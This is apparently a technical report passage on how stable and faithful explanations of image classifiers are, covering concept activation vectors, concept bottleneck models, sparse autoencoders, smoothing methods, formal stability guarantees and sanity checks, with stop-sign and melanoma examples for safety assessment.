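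The choice of concept images and contrast images can also change what the CAV means. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for features that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as the contrast, the classifiers in step 3 separated the two sets with only 50–65% accuracy, where 50% is guessing. With images labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the CAV for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

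Yet many of those scores were similar across layers, regardless of the contrast images used, and the scores for irregular features were high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. An assessor who checked only stability and plausibility would have accepted these scores.

Correlated concepts cause a related problem, because a high score for one could reflect the other. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes and trained one network on data in which every colour was equally likely for every shape, and another on data in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", the score for "red" was high only in the second network. That network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. When red and triangle always occurred together, the CAVs for the two concepts became almost identical.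 Stop signs have the same problem, since nearly every octagonal sign on the road is red. A high score for "octagon" could reflect the colour, and it could change if the analyst added grey octagons to the concept images, even though the network stayed the same.

### The choice of layer

How much a concept score can change under input noise depends on the layer where it is computed. In the small network from earlier sections, the hidden activations are $x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and the output is their sum. The derivative along any direction $v$ in that layer is $v_1+v_2$ for every input, so noise cannot change it. At the input layer, the derivative along (0.8, −0.6) still changes sign, as before, when noise changes which of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is larger.

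In ResNet-50 and many other image classifiers, only averaging and a linear layer follow the last convolutional block, so the derivative of a class score in a concept's direction there is the same for every image. A single concept activation vector (CAV) therefore gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, which is stable under input noise but doesn't show how one image differs from another. Retraining the CAV with new random images can still switch the score from 0 to 1.

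CAVs from two layers also test different things. Nicolson and colleagues proved that adding a vector to an earlier layer's activations can have the same effect, for every input, as adding another vector at a later layer only if the part of the network in between is linear, apart from a component that repeats periodically along the first vector. Real networks are very unlikely to meet that condition.

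To measure the disagreement in practice, they checked whether each layer's TCAV score fell above or below chance. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.87 for ResNet-50 on photographs, across 6 classes and 16 concepts, and 0.84 on the coloured shapes. At least one of the four layers contradicted the others (a score of 0.5 or less) in 14% of cases for the photographs and 23% for the shapes. These include the even splits, which made up 2.1% and 5.5% of all cases.

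In the melanoma network, the concept "ruler" (dermatologists often photograph a lesion next to one) had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at a later one. The two CAVs were almost equally accurate, so accuracy was no reason to trust one over the other. A manufacturer could not use this result to show that the network ignores rulers, and would mislead the assessor by reporting only a convenient layer. Choosing the layers in advance and reporting all of them prevents this selective reporting.

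### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has no need for a CAV search afterwards, because it predicts through named concepts. One part of the network turns the image into concept scores $c_1,\dots,c_K$, and a second part, often linear, turns those into the output:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

The attribution of concept $i$ can be $w_i c_i$. Like Shapley values, these attributions contain no gradients, so a small change in the concept scores changes them only slightly.

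The explanation can still change while the prediction stays the same, if changes in different concepts cancel out. Suppose "octagonal" and "red" both have weight 3. If noise moves their scores from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.8), the output does not change, but the main reason for it switches from shape to colour. Having fewer outputs allows more of these changes. With 15 concepts and 200 bird species, holding all 200 class scores fixed normally fixes all 15 concepts too. With 12 concepts and a single score for melanoma, the concepts can change in 11 independent directions without changing the score.

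Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a ResNet-50 classifier with a bottleneck version built on the same network. They generated the input images and altered them either by adding noise to the generator's internal code or by switching concepts, such as a wing colour, on or off. On bird images, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength of disturbance, but only the difference with five concepts switched remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That test was lenient because its five samples came from the same pool and could overlap. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, both models hardly ever changed their predictions.

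They also found that the number of concepts that changed in the generated image was a poor guide to whether the prediction changed, and that how far the model's own concept scores moved was a better one. They explain that the model relies mainly on concepts relevant to its task, so others can change without consequence. If so, a simple count of changed concepts overstates the instability that matters, and an assessor should weight each change by $w_i$. But neither measure was limited to cases where the prediction stayed the same, and noise in a generator's code can alter an object's appearance in ways that sensor noise does not.

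Large weights may also make predictions more sensitive to concept errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) corrupted up to 50% of the predicted concepts and compared a weighted sum with a rule that picks the class whose typical concept profile is closest to the predicted one. Accuracy fell for both, but less for the closest-profile rule, possibly because errors in heavily weighted concepts dominate a weighted sum.

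Studies of worst-case perturbations report different results for explanations and predictions. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues found in 2023 that deliberate attacks often destabilise concept scores, while Rasheed and colleagues found in 2024 that bottleneck models kept more of their accuracy under weak to moderate attacks. These findings are compatible because the first is about the explanation and the second about the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) adds that an attacker can target the concept scores directly, and describes models as even more vulnerable there than at the input.

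A model's design can reduce how much its concept attributions change under noise. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) arrange concepts in a hierarchy, so that "dog" lies inside "animal", and count a concept as active only if the image falls within its region. They report that this method is more robust to corrupted images than the usual similarity scores. A small change to an image at the edge of a region can still add or remove a concept, but the concept's score is then close to zero.

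### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without anyone naming them first. It is a second network that rewrites the activations $a$ of the first as a longer list $z$, in which only a few entries are nonzero, and then reconstructs $a$ from that list. A common version minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $\hat a(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favours short explanations. *Position* (2025), which argues for using these networks to discover unknown concepts, calls an entry interpretable if its value corresponds to the presence or absence of a single concept. People or language models supply the names afterwards.

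Sparsity makes the list of active entries easy to read but sensitive to small changes in entries near zero. Noise can reduce an entry from 0.01 to zero, which changes the list but hardly affects the reconstruction. Comparing the entries' values is therefore fairer than comparing which entries are active.

An older result on images suggests that the type of disturbance matters more. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that sparse codes are robust to noise but change a lot under distortions that leave the object's class unchanged. A classifier trained on the codes with many labels could still be robust to those distortions, so predictions were again more stable than the representation behind them. The codes described the images themselves rather than a deep network's activations, so the result is a reason to test whether codes of activations behave the same way,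 but not enough to predict that they will.

For language models, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests the worst case by editing the input text. The test must assume that small edits change the text's meaning only slightly, which inserting a single "not" would violate. Sensor noise rarely changes what an image shows, so this assumption is safer for noisy images.

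Even if the entries were stable, the network might not use them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a sparse feature may help reconstruct an activation without playing a causal role in the network's computation. They work at Guide Labs, which trains concepts into its models, so they stand to benefit from this criticism, but it is correct.

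### Missing evidence from medicine and driving

The melanoma experiment by Nicolson and colleagues varied the layers and the contrast images but not the noise in the image being explained. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, to compare a network's concepts with a specialist's knowledge, which tests plausibility. Neither experiment shows how much a concept score changes when a scanner takes the same image twice and the diagnosis stays the same.

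None of the studies in this section tests a vehicle's perception system, and results on bird photographs, everyday objects and coloured shapes cannot substitute for such a test. Object detectors add a complication because a concept such as "red" may be present in several objects at once, and a CAV trained on whole images does not distinguish between them. A manufacturer has no basis for claiming that concept scores are more stable than heatmaps until someone measures the scores on repeated frames of the same road scene, with the CAV, layer and detected object held fixed.

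## Can explanations be made stable, and can stability be proved?

Averaging an explanation over noisy copies of the input often makes it more stable. Researchers can also prove some forms of stability, but the proofs cover much less than a safety assessor would want. Multiplicative smoothing and soft stability limit how a prediction changes when the model receives more of an image, but they don't address input noise. Pixel-level guarantees cover changes to the image itself, but only those much smaller than ordinary camera noise.

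### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big]$$

In the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example, the gradient is (1, 0) for noisy copies in which $x_1$ is larger and (0, 1) for the rest. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $x_1$ is larger in 52.8% of the noisy copies of (1.00, 0.99), so the averaged attribution is about (0.53, 0.47). At (0.99, 1.00) it is about (0.47, 0.53), whereas the plain gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

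These values assume an unlimited number of copies. With 50 copies, each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.07, and $x_1$ ranks higher in only about 60% of runs. Raising that to 95% takes almost 900 copies. SmoothGrad therefore replaces some sensitivity to the input with sampling error, which more computing time can reduce.

The exact average also has a provable limit. If $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$, the attributions of two inputs at distance $d$ differ by at most

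$$\frac{L\,d}{\sigma}$$

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, state the equivalent result for noise added to a network's parameters, and the same argument works for noise added to its input. In the example, $L = 1$ and $d = 0.014$, so the limit is 0.14, and the actual change is 0.08. Unlike the curvature bounds, this limit holds at ReLU kinks, because averaging rounds them off. However, it requires $L$, the network's steepest slope, which Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, point out is often intractable to compute and hard to approximate.

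### What smoothing costs

SmoothGrad's attribution is the exact gradient of the average of $f$ over the noisy copies of the input, rather than of $f$ itself. At (1.00, 0.99), that average is 1.05, while $f$ is 1.00. More noise makes the attribution more stable but moves it further from the gradient of the network that makes the predictions.

Ye and Farnia bound both effects. Their fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed and the plain gradient, and for $m$ input values it is at most

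$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt m$$

where $\Lambda$ depends on the network's weights. Their stability error measures how much the attributions change when developers replace one training example and train again. The bound on it is proportional to

$$\sigma^{-1/(1+\beta c)}$$

where $\beta$ describes how sharply the training loss curves and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling the noise doubles the fidelity bound and lowers the stability bound by 29%.

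The stability bound does not apply to input noise, and Ye and Farnia acknowledge that their kind of stability does not imply robustness to worst-case perturbations. The fidelity bound also requires a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks do not have. Right next to the line $x_1 = x_2$, the distance between the smoothed and plain gradients is about 0.7, however small the noise.

Ye and Farnia tested the effect on two ResNet-50 networks, each trained on a different half-million ImageNet photographs. They used 100 copies of each image, with noise of 15% of the pixel range. The table compares the two networks' heatmaps for the same photographs. The overlap of the 500 highest-scoring pixels is an approximation calculated from the published IoU. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%.

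| Method | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.16 | 0.23 | 11% | 22% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.33 | 16% | 28% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 0.85 | 20% | 27% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.87 | 0.89 | 23% | 36% |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap for the gradient, but more than three quarters of the top pixels still differed between the two networks. For Grad-CAM, the SSIM fell slightly because smoothing sometimes changed one network's heatmap much more than the other's. A manufacturer that retrains its network therefore needs new heatmaps, even if it uses smoothing.

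Other results also suggest that smoothing reduces fidelity. Myana and colleagues revealed the pixels of each image in the order of their scores and recorded how quickly the network's confidence rose. SmoothGrad did worst of six methods on all six networks in their main comparison. On ResNet-101, for example, it scored 0.18, against 0.40 for Integrated Gradients.

A smoothed attribution can be far from the plain gradient and still describe the function better. If a manufacturer's claim is about changes of around 0.1, the smoothed attribution (0.53, 0.47) is more accurate than the gradient (1, 0), which holds only until $x_1$ falls by 0.01. The noise level should therefore be chosen to match the range of inputs that the claim covers, not to make the heatmaps look tidy, and the test report should state it.

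### A median instead of an average

A few extreme gradients can dominate an average. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, therefore work with the median. Their method, MeTFA, explains $N$ noisy copies of the input and tests each pixel separately. If the median of a pixel's scores were below a threshold $h$, each copy would have at most a 50% chance of scoring above $h$. The probability that at least $k$ copies do so, for $k$ above $N/2$, is then at most

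$$\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\frac{1}{2^N}$$

With 10 copies, nine scores above the threshold give a probability of 1.1%, so at the 5% level MeTFA marks the pixel as important. Eight give 5.5%, which is too high. MeTFA marks a pixel as unimportant by the same rule in reverse and leaves the rest undecided. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it works with few copies.

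In the $\max$ example, with noise of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and 10 copies, MeTFA would leave both features undecided in about 98% of runs, which is sensible because they matter about equally.

MeTFA can also produce a smoothed heatmap by averaging only the scores inside a confidence interval for the median. This works less well in the example because the median gradient is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99), where $x_1$ is larger in slightly more than half of the noisy copies, and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). With more copies, the smoothed heatmap approaches the median, so it comes closer to flipping completely between the two inputs, while SmoothGrad's average hardly changes.

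Gan and colleagues tested the smoothed heatmaps on 100 photographs with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the network's output when that pixel is visible. On DenseNet-169, smoothing reduced the average standard deviation of a pixel's score under noise from 0.116 to about 0.051. The noise used for smoothing did not have to match the noise in the test. MeTFA also made LIME and the plain gradient steadier but had little effect on ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that was already stable.

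The comparison favours MeTFA because RISE is itself a sampling method and MeTFA used more samples. Each RISE run used 1,000 random masks, so a MeTFA heatmap built from 10 runs used 10,000. Averaging 10 independent runs of the same image would cut sampling error from 0.116 to 0.037. Comparing MeTFA with plain RISE at 10,000 masks would show how much of the improvement comes from handling input noise.

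The significance level also applies to each pixel separately, and a 224 × 224 image involves 50,176 tests. If every pixel's median were just below the threshold, MeTFA with 10 copies would still mark about 540 pixels as important. An assessor should therefore not read "significant at the 5% level" as a statement about the whole heatmap.

### Training for lower curvature

SmoothGrad and MeTFA leave the network as it is and smooth only the explanation. Developers can instead train the network to curve less, by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

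$$\text{loss} + \mu\,\lVert H\rVert_F^2$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, $H$ has almost 23 billion entries, too many to compute at every training step. A developer can estimate the penalty from random directions $v$, each with independent standard normal entries, and a small step $\epsilon$:

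$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla f(x+\epsilon v)-\nabla f(x)}{\epsilon}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Hv\rVert^2 = \lVert H\rVert_F^2$$

The penalty directly reduces the average effect of Gaussian noise on the gradient. It also limits the worst case, because the curvature in any single direction cannot exceed $\lVert H\rVert_F$. A ReLU network bends only at its kinks, so the exact penalty is zero everywhere else, and developers have to use a smooth activation function or steps large enough to cross kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a Hessian penalty in 2020, along with smoother activation functions and weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small.

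In experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, several training changes sharply reduced the worst-case movement of the gradient, which suggests that this approach works. It also has an advantage for certification because the explanation and the prediction come from the same function. But changing the training produces a new network, so the manufacturer must repeat the performance tests. Anani and colleagues also point out that such defences improve robustness in experiments without giving a theoretical guarantee.

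### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

ERIG is the variant of Integrated Gradients whose temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly features share each rise in the output. It changes neither the network nor the input. Its developers, Myana and colleagues, report that on ImageNet it was on average about 55 times as stable as the next-best method. That figure combines several measures, some of which favour methods with small scores. The table shows relative input stability, which corrects for score size. Lower values mean less movement. Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one, came second on every network.

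| Network | ERIG | Blur Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 30 | 102 |
| EfficientNet | 1.3 | 6.3 | 19 | 17 |
| MobileNetV4 | 2.2 | 9.9 | 23 | 24 |
| ViT-Base | 4.9 | 7.1 | 21 | 12 |
| EVA-02 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 134 | 17 |
| DeiT3 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 42 | 40 |

ERIG is ahead on all six networks, but by a factor that ranges from 1.4 to 13. Correcting for heatmap size matters even more for SmoothGrad. On ResNet-101, its heatmaps moved only a fifth as far as those of Integrated Gradients in absolute terms, but more than three times as far relative to their size. Sampling error may have contributed, since SmoothGrad used only 50 noisy copies.

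Myana and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000. Fidelity and the match with the labelled object peaked at around $\tau = 3$. Below that value, the attributions moved much more under small input changes, and above it, stability improved little. They had to find this value by experiment because the constants in their bound generally cannot be computed for a deep network. A manufacturer can therefore use the theorem to explain why a higher temperature helps, but cannot get a number from it for a safety case. Networks built to have a known maximum slope might be an exception, which Myana and colleagues leave to future work.

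ERIG is cheap, though. It needs only the 200 points on its path, while smoothing Integrated Gradients over 50 noisy copies would need 10,000.

### Adding features to an explanation

Many explanations select part of the input, such as the quarter of an image with the highest scores. One can test a selection by hiding everything else and checking whether the model still predicts the same class. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the selected quarter of a photograph, but predicted "axolotl" when one more patch was revealed. If one extra patch can change the prediction, the selection poorly explains why the model predicted "goldfish".

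Their remedy, multiplicative smoothing, replaces the classifier with an average over partly hidden images:

1. Divide the image into patches (64 in their experiments).
2. Hide patches at random, so that each stays visible with probability $\lambda$.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. Repeat with other random masks and average the class probabilities.

Suppose someone now reveals one more patch. It makes a difference only in the masks that keep it visible, which are a fraction $\lambda$ of the total. The average probability of any class can therefore change by at most $\lambda$. With $r$ extra patches, the leading class can lose at most $\lambda r$ and the runner-up can gain at most $\lambda r$. The leading class stays ahead as long as $r$ is smaller than

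$$\frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the averaged probabilities of the two top classes when only the selected patches are available.

Suppose the selected patches of a road image give "stop sign" a probability of 0.85 and "speed limit" 0.05. With $\lambda = 1/4$, the formula gives 1.6, so adding any one patch will not change the prediction. With $\lambda = 1/8$, it gives 3.2, so adding any three will not change it. Since $p_A - p_B$ cannot exceed 1, the guarantee covers at most $1/(2\lambda)$ added patches, and $\lambda$ must be at most 1/2 for it to cover even one.

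The proof uses only each patch's own probability of staying visible, so the masks need not be independent. Xue and colleagues therefore use a fixed cycle of 64 masks. With $\lambda = 1/4$, each patch is visible in exactly 16 of them. Running the classifier once per mask gives the average without sampling error.

The guarantee holds for the averaged classifier, not the original, so a manufacturer could use it only by putting the averaged version in the product. Each prediction then takes 64 runs, and accuracy falls as $\lambda$ gets smaller, especially for ResNet-50. Transformers are less affected by hidden patches.

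The guarantee is also conservative. Xue and colleagues searched for additions to a selection that would change the prediction, and often found none even when they allowed additions of up to half the image. A search can miss such additions, so the true limit lies between the proven limit and the observed one.

When so few patches are added, a tester could more simply try every combination on the original classifier. If the explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, there are only 1,176 ways to add one or two of the other 48. Testing them all would show whether the explanation is stable for that image, without smoothing or any loss of accuracy. With up to four extra patches, the number of combinations rises to about 213,000, and a proof or a sample becomes more attractive.

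### Estimating stability by sampling

Jin and colleagues, who include two of the developers of multiplicative smoothing, replaced "always" with "how often". Their soft stability is the share $\tau_r$ of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, they draw $N$ additions at random, run the original classifier on each and count how often the class stays the same. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability that the estimate $\hat\tau_r$ is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

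$$\Pr\big(|\hat\tau_r-\tau_r|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep this probability below $\delta$, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the bound is $\ln 20/0.02 = 149.8$, so 150 samples are enough. The number does not depend on the size of the image or the network, but it rises to almost 26,500 for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$.

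Fewer samples suffice if none of them changes the prediction. Then $N \ge \ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ samples are enough to conclude that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the additions changes the class, or 22 samples for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, their term for the case where no addition changes the prediction. But 22 samples without a change only make it unlikely that more than 10% of additions change the prediction, and a few may well do so.

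Their image experiments had 196 patches, of which the explanation selected 49. If just one of the remaining 147 patches changes the class whenever it is visible, a sample of 150 additions with $r = 1$ misses it 36% of the time. Testing each patch once would take fewer runs and be certain to find it. Sampling with $r = 2$ also rarely tests a patch on its own, since almost 99% of the possible additions then contain exactly two.

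The sampling estimate works even when 100 patches are added, while multiplicative smoothing with $\lambda = 1/4$ cannot guarantee stability beyond two. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, selections by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those by gradient-based methods, and all of these methods had higher rates than random selection. On short texts, the methods were harder to tell apart.

Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They proved a related result for a simplified classifier: if the original has a stability rate of at least $1 - q$, where $q$ comes from their analysis of the function, the smoothed version has a rate of at least $1 - \lambda q$. For $q = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the lower limit rises from 80% to 90%.

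Both approaches test whether a selection is sufficient for the prediction. This matters for a claim such as "the network recognises the sign by its lettering", because a selection that covers the lettering should still lead to "stop sign" when parts of the junction also appear. But neither approach tests whether camera noise would change the selection. If noise shifts the heatmap and the selection changes, the new selection needs its own guarantee. The classifier also has to classify images with most of their patches missing, which road cameras don't produce, so Xue and colleagues trained their networks further on such images.

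### Guarantees for single pixels

The pixel-level method by Anani and colleagues deals with changes to the image itself. It works with any attribution method:

1. Make many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute a heatmap for each copy and mark the top $K$% of its pixels.
3. For each pixel, estimate how often it is in the top $K$%.
4. Label it "important" if the share is above a threshold $\tau$ of at least 0.5, "unimportant" if it is outside the top $K$% in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, and otherwise give no label.

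For every labelled pixel, the guarantee covers all changes to the image with a total length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The length is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17.

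In the $\max$ example with $\sigma = 0.01$, $x_1$ has the higher score in 76% of the noisy copies of (1.00, 0.99), so at $\tau = 0.75$ it gets the label "important", with $R = 0.0067$. Moving the input by that distance straight towards the line $x_1 = x_2$ lowers the share to 51%, so $x_1$ would lose its label but would not get the opposite one. The calculation supports the claim that no change shorter than $R$ can turn "important" into "unimportant" or the reverse. This is weaker than the theorem as Anani and colleagues state it, which reads as if the label always stayed the same. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $x_1$ is ahead in only 53% of the noisy copies of the original input, and neither feature gets a label.

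The labels apply to the smoothed heatmap, which summarizes what most noisy copies show. The heatmap a doctor or engineer would compute from the original image alone can still change a lot within the radius. The guarantee also does not cover the predicted class, which requires a separate calculation for a smoothed classifier.

The shares are estimates too. For 99.9% confidence in all labels of a 224 × 224 image at once, with $\tau = 0.75$ and a simple correction for 50,176 pixels, even a pixel that is in the top $K$% in every noisy copy needs at least 62 copies. Pixels whose shares are closer to $\tau$ need far more.

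A radius of 0.17 is small compared with real noise. Spread equally over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each by only 0.11 on the 0 to 255 scale. The camera in the stop-sign example has noise with a standard deviation of 2 on that scale, which gives a length of about 3.0, or 18 times the radius. With $\tau = 0.75$, a radius that covers this noise would require $\sigma = 4.5$, which is more than four times the whole range of pixel values, and no classifier could recognise anything in images that noisy.

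Camera noise may still leave the labels unchanged, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. If a tester sets $\sigma$ to the camera's measured noise level, the share that step 3 gives for each pixel directly estimates how often that pixel stays in the top $K$% of the ordinary heatmap in use. These shares may be more useful to an assessor than the radius.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. They measured the share of pixels with a guaranteed label, how well the guaranteed pixels pointed to the right picture in a grid, and how much the network's confidence fell when they removed the pixels guaranteed to be important. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE offered the best balance.

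The share of labelled pixels can mislead on its own. If $K$ is 5, at least 95% of each heatmap's pixels are outside the top group, so a method can score high by consistently keeping the same background pixels out of that group. Reporting how many pixels are labelled "important" would show whether the guarantee covers the part of the explanation that people look at.

### From one image to a product

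All three kinds of guarantee concern one image at a time, but they differ in what they apply to.

| Guarantee | Applies to | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative smoothing | prediction of the smoothed classifier | every addition of up to $r$ patches |
| Soft stability | prediction of the original classifier | a stated share of random additions |
| Pixel-level | labels in the smoothed heatmap | every image change shorter than $R$ |

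A certification claim covers a population, such as all stop signs on German public roads. Xue and colleagues come closer to such a claim by reporting the share of 2,000 ImageNet images that reaches each radius. A manufacturer could do the same with a random sample of road images, and the result would hold for roads like those in the sample. At a confidence level of 90% ($\delta = 0.1$), up to 10% of the individual estimates may be off by more than the stated error, which could mean 200 of the 2,000 images. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.001 would reduce that number to about 2, while raising the number of samples per image only from 150 to about 380.

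None of the three covers the most important case for input noise, which is the original heatmap under the noise of a real device. The sampling argument behind soft stability can cover it, because Hoeffding's inequality works for any yes-or-no outcome. The tester adds realistic noise instead of patches, then checks whether the class stays the same and whether the heatmap keeps at least half of its top pixels. With 150 independent noisy copies of one image, the share that pass both checks is within 10 percentage points of the true share, with 90% confidence.

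The same calculation works for a population if each of the 150 trials uses a new, randomly drawn image with its own noise. The result then describes the share of images in use whose explanations remain stable under the noise. The calculation requires no smoothing or knowledge of the network's slope or curvature. But it does not rule out rare reversals, and its reliability depends on how closely the simulated noise matches the device's noise.

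## Does a stable explanation show what the model relied on?

A stable explanation does not show what the model relied on, because an explanation can be stable without using the model at all. For example, a simple edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness by taking the difference between neighbouring pixels. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 2 on the 0–255 scale changes that difference by about 2.8, while the border of a stop sign against the sky may produce a difference of 100. The sign's outline therefore hardly changes under noise, and an engineer could mistake it for the heatmap of a network that recognises signs by their shape. But the filter would draw the same outline for a network that used only the pole. An explanation that is exactly right about the model can also change sharply under a small change in input. The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is correct at both (1.00,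 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), although it moves entirely from one feature to the other.

### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test of whether a heatmap depends on what a network has learned. The tester computes a heatmap for a trained network, replaces the learned weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot show what the network learned. An edge detector fails this test because it uses only the input image. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer down. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

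The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation heatmap by Grad-CAM's. The heatmaps from these two methods also looked most like the output of an edge detector.

A heatmap can outline objects even if the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding ReLU units are active. Where the image is uniform, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even with random weights.

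For Integrated Gradients, the test result depends on how the tester compares the heatmaps. After randomisation, the bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the heatmap, and the rank correlation stayed high when the comparison ignored the signs of the scores but fell to about zero almost immediately when it included them. The results differ because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so black pixels always score zero with a black baseline. Suppose 20% of the pixels in an image of a digit are equally bright and the rest are black. Two heatmaps that multiply this image by unrelated random gradients have a rank correlation of 0.98 without signs and 0 with them.

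Grad-CAM's result is less clear than usually reported, because by SSIM its heatmaps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. The metric still matters in newer work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that, in the same test on its own model, similarity was higher by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

The test is also biased against stable methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) points out that a noisy explanation can score better because random variation makes the heatmaps from before and after randomisation differ. A method that returned new random numbers each time would pass. Randomising only the top layers also leaves some activation patterns in lower layers nearly intact, so a low-noise explanation should stay somewhat similar to the original.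 Testers can partly correct for the noise by running the method twice on the unchanged network and counting only the additional difference after randomisation.

Even passing fully proves only that the heatmap depends on the weights. An attribution method that always assigned the gradient's scores to the wrong features would also pass. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a vehicle uses, but the same limit applies.

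### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

Deletion tests measure fidelity more directly. The tester hides the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the model's output falls. If the model relied on those pixels, the output should fall further than when the tester hides random ones.

Deletion tests work poorly when a model has two sources of the same information. At (1.00, 0.99), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ only from 1.00 to 0.99, because $x_2$ becomes the maximum. Setting $x_2$ to zero doesn't change the output. The test ranks the features correctly, but by a margin of only 0.01, which measurement error could easily hide in a real network. Similarly, a network might rely on the lettering on a stop sign but use the octagonal shape when the lettering is missing. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the lettering would then do badly in a deletion test.

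Hiding pixels also creates images unlike any the network saw in training. A grey patch on a sign may lower the score because the patch is unfamiliar, even if the network normally ignores that part of the sign. The ROAR benchmark, which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, addresses this by retraining the network on the damaged images. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that ROAR showed many popular methods were no better than random at identifying important pixels. However, the retrained network is not the one in the product, and it may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

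### What one faithful explanation allows an assessor to infer

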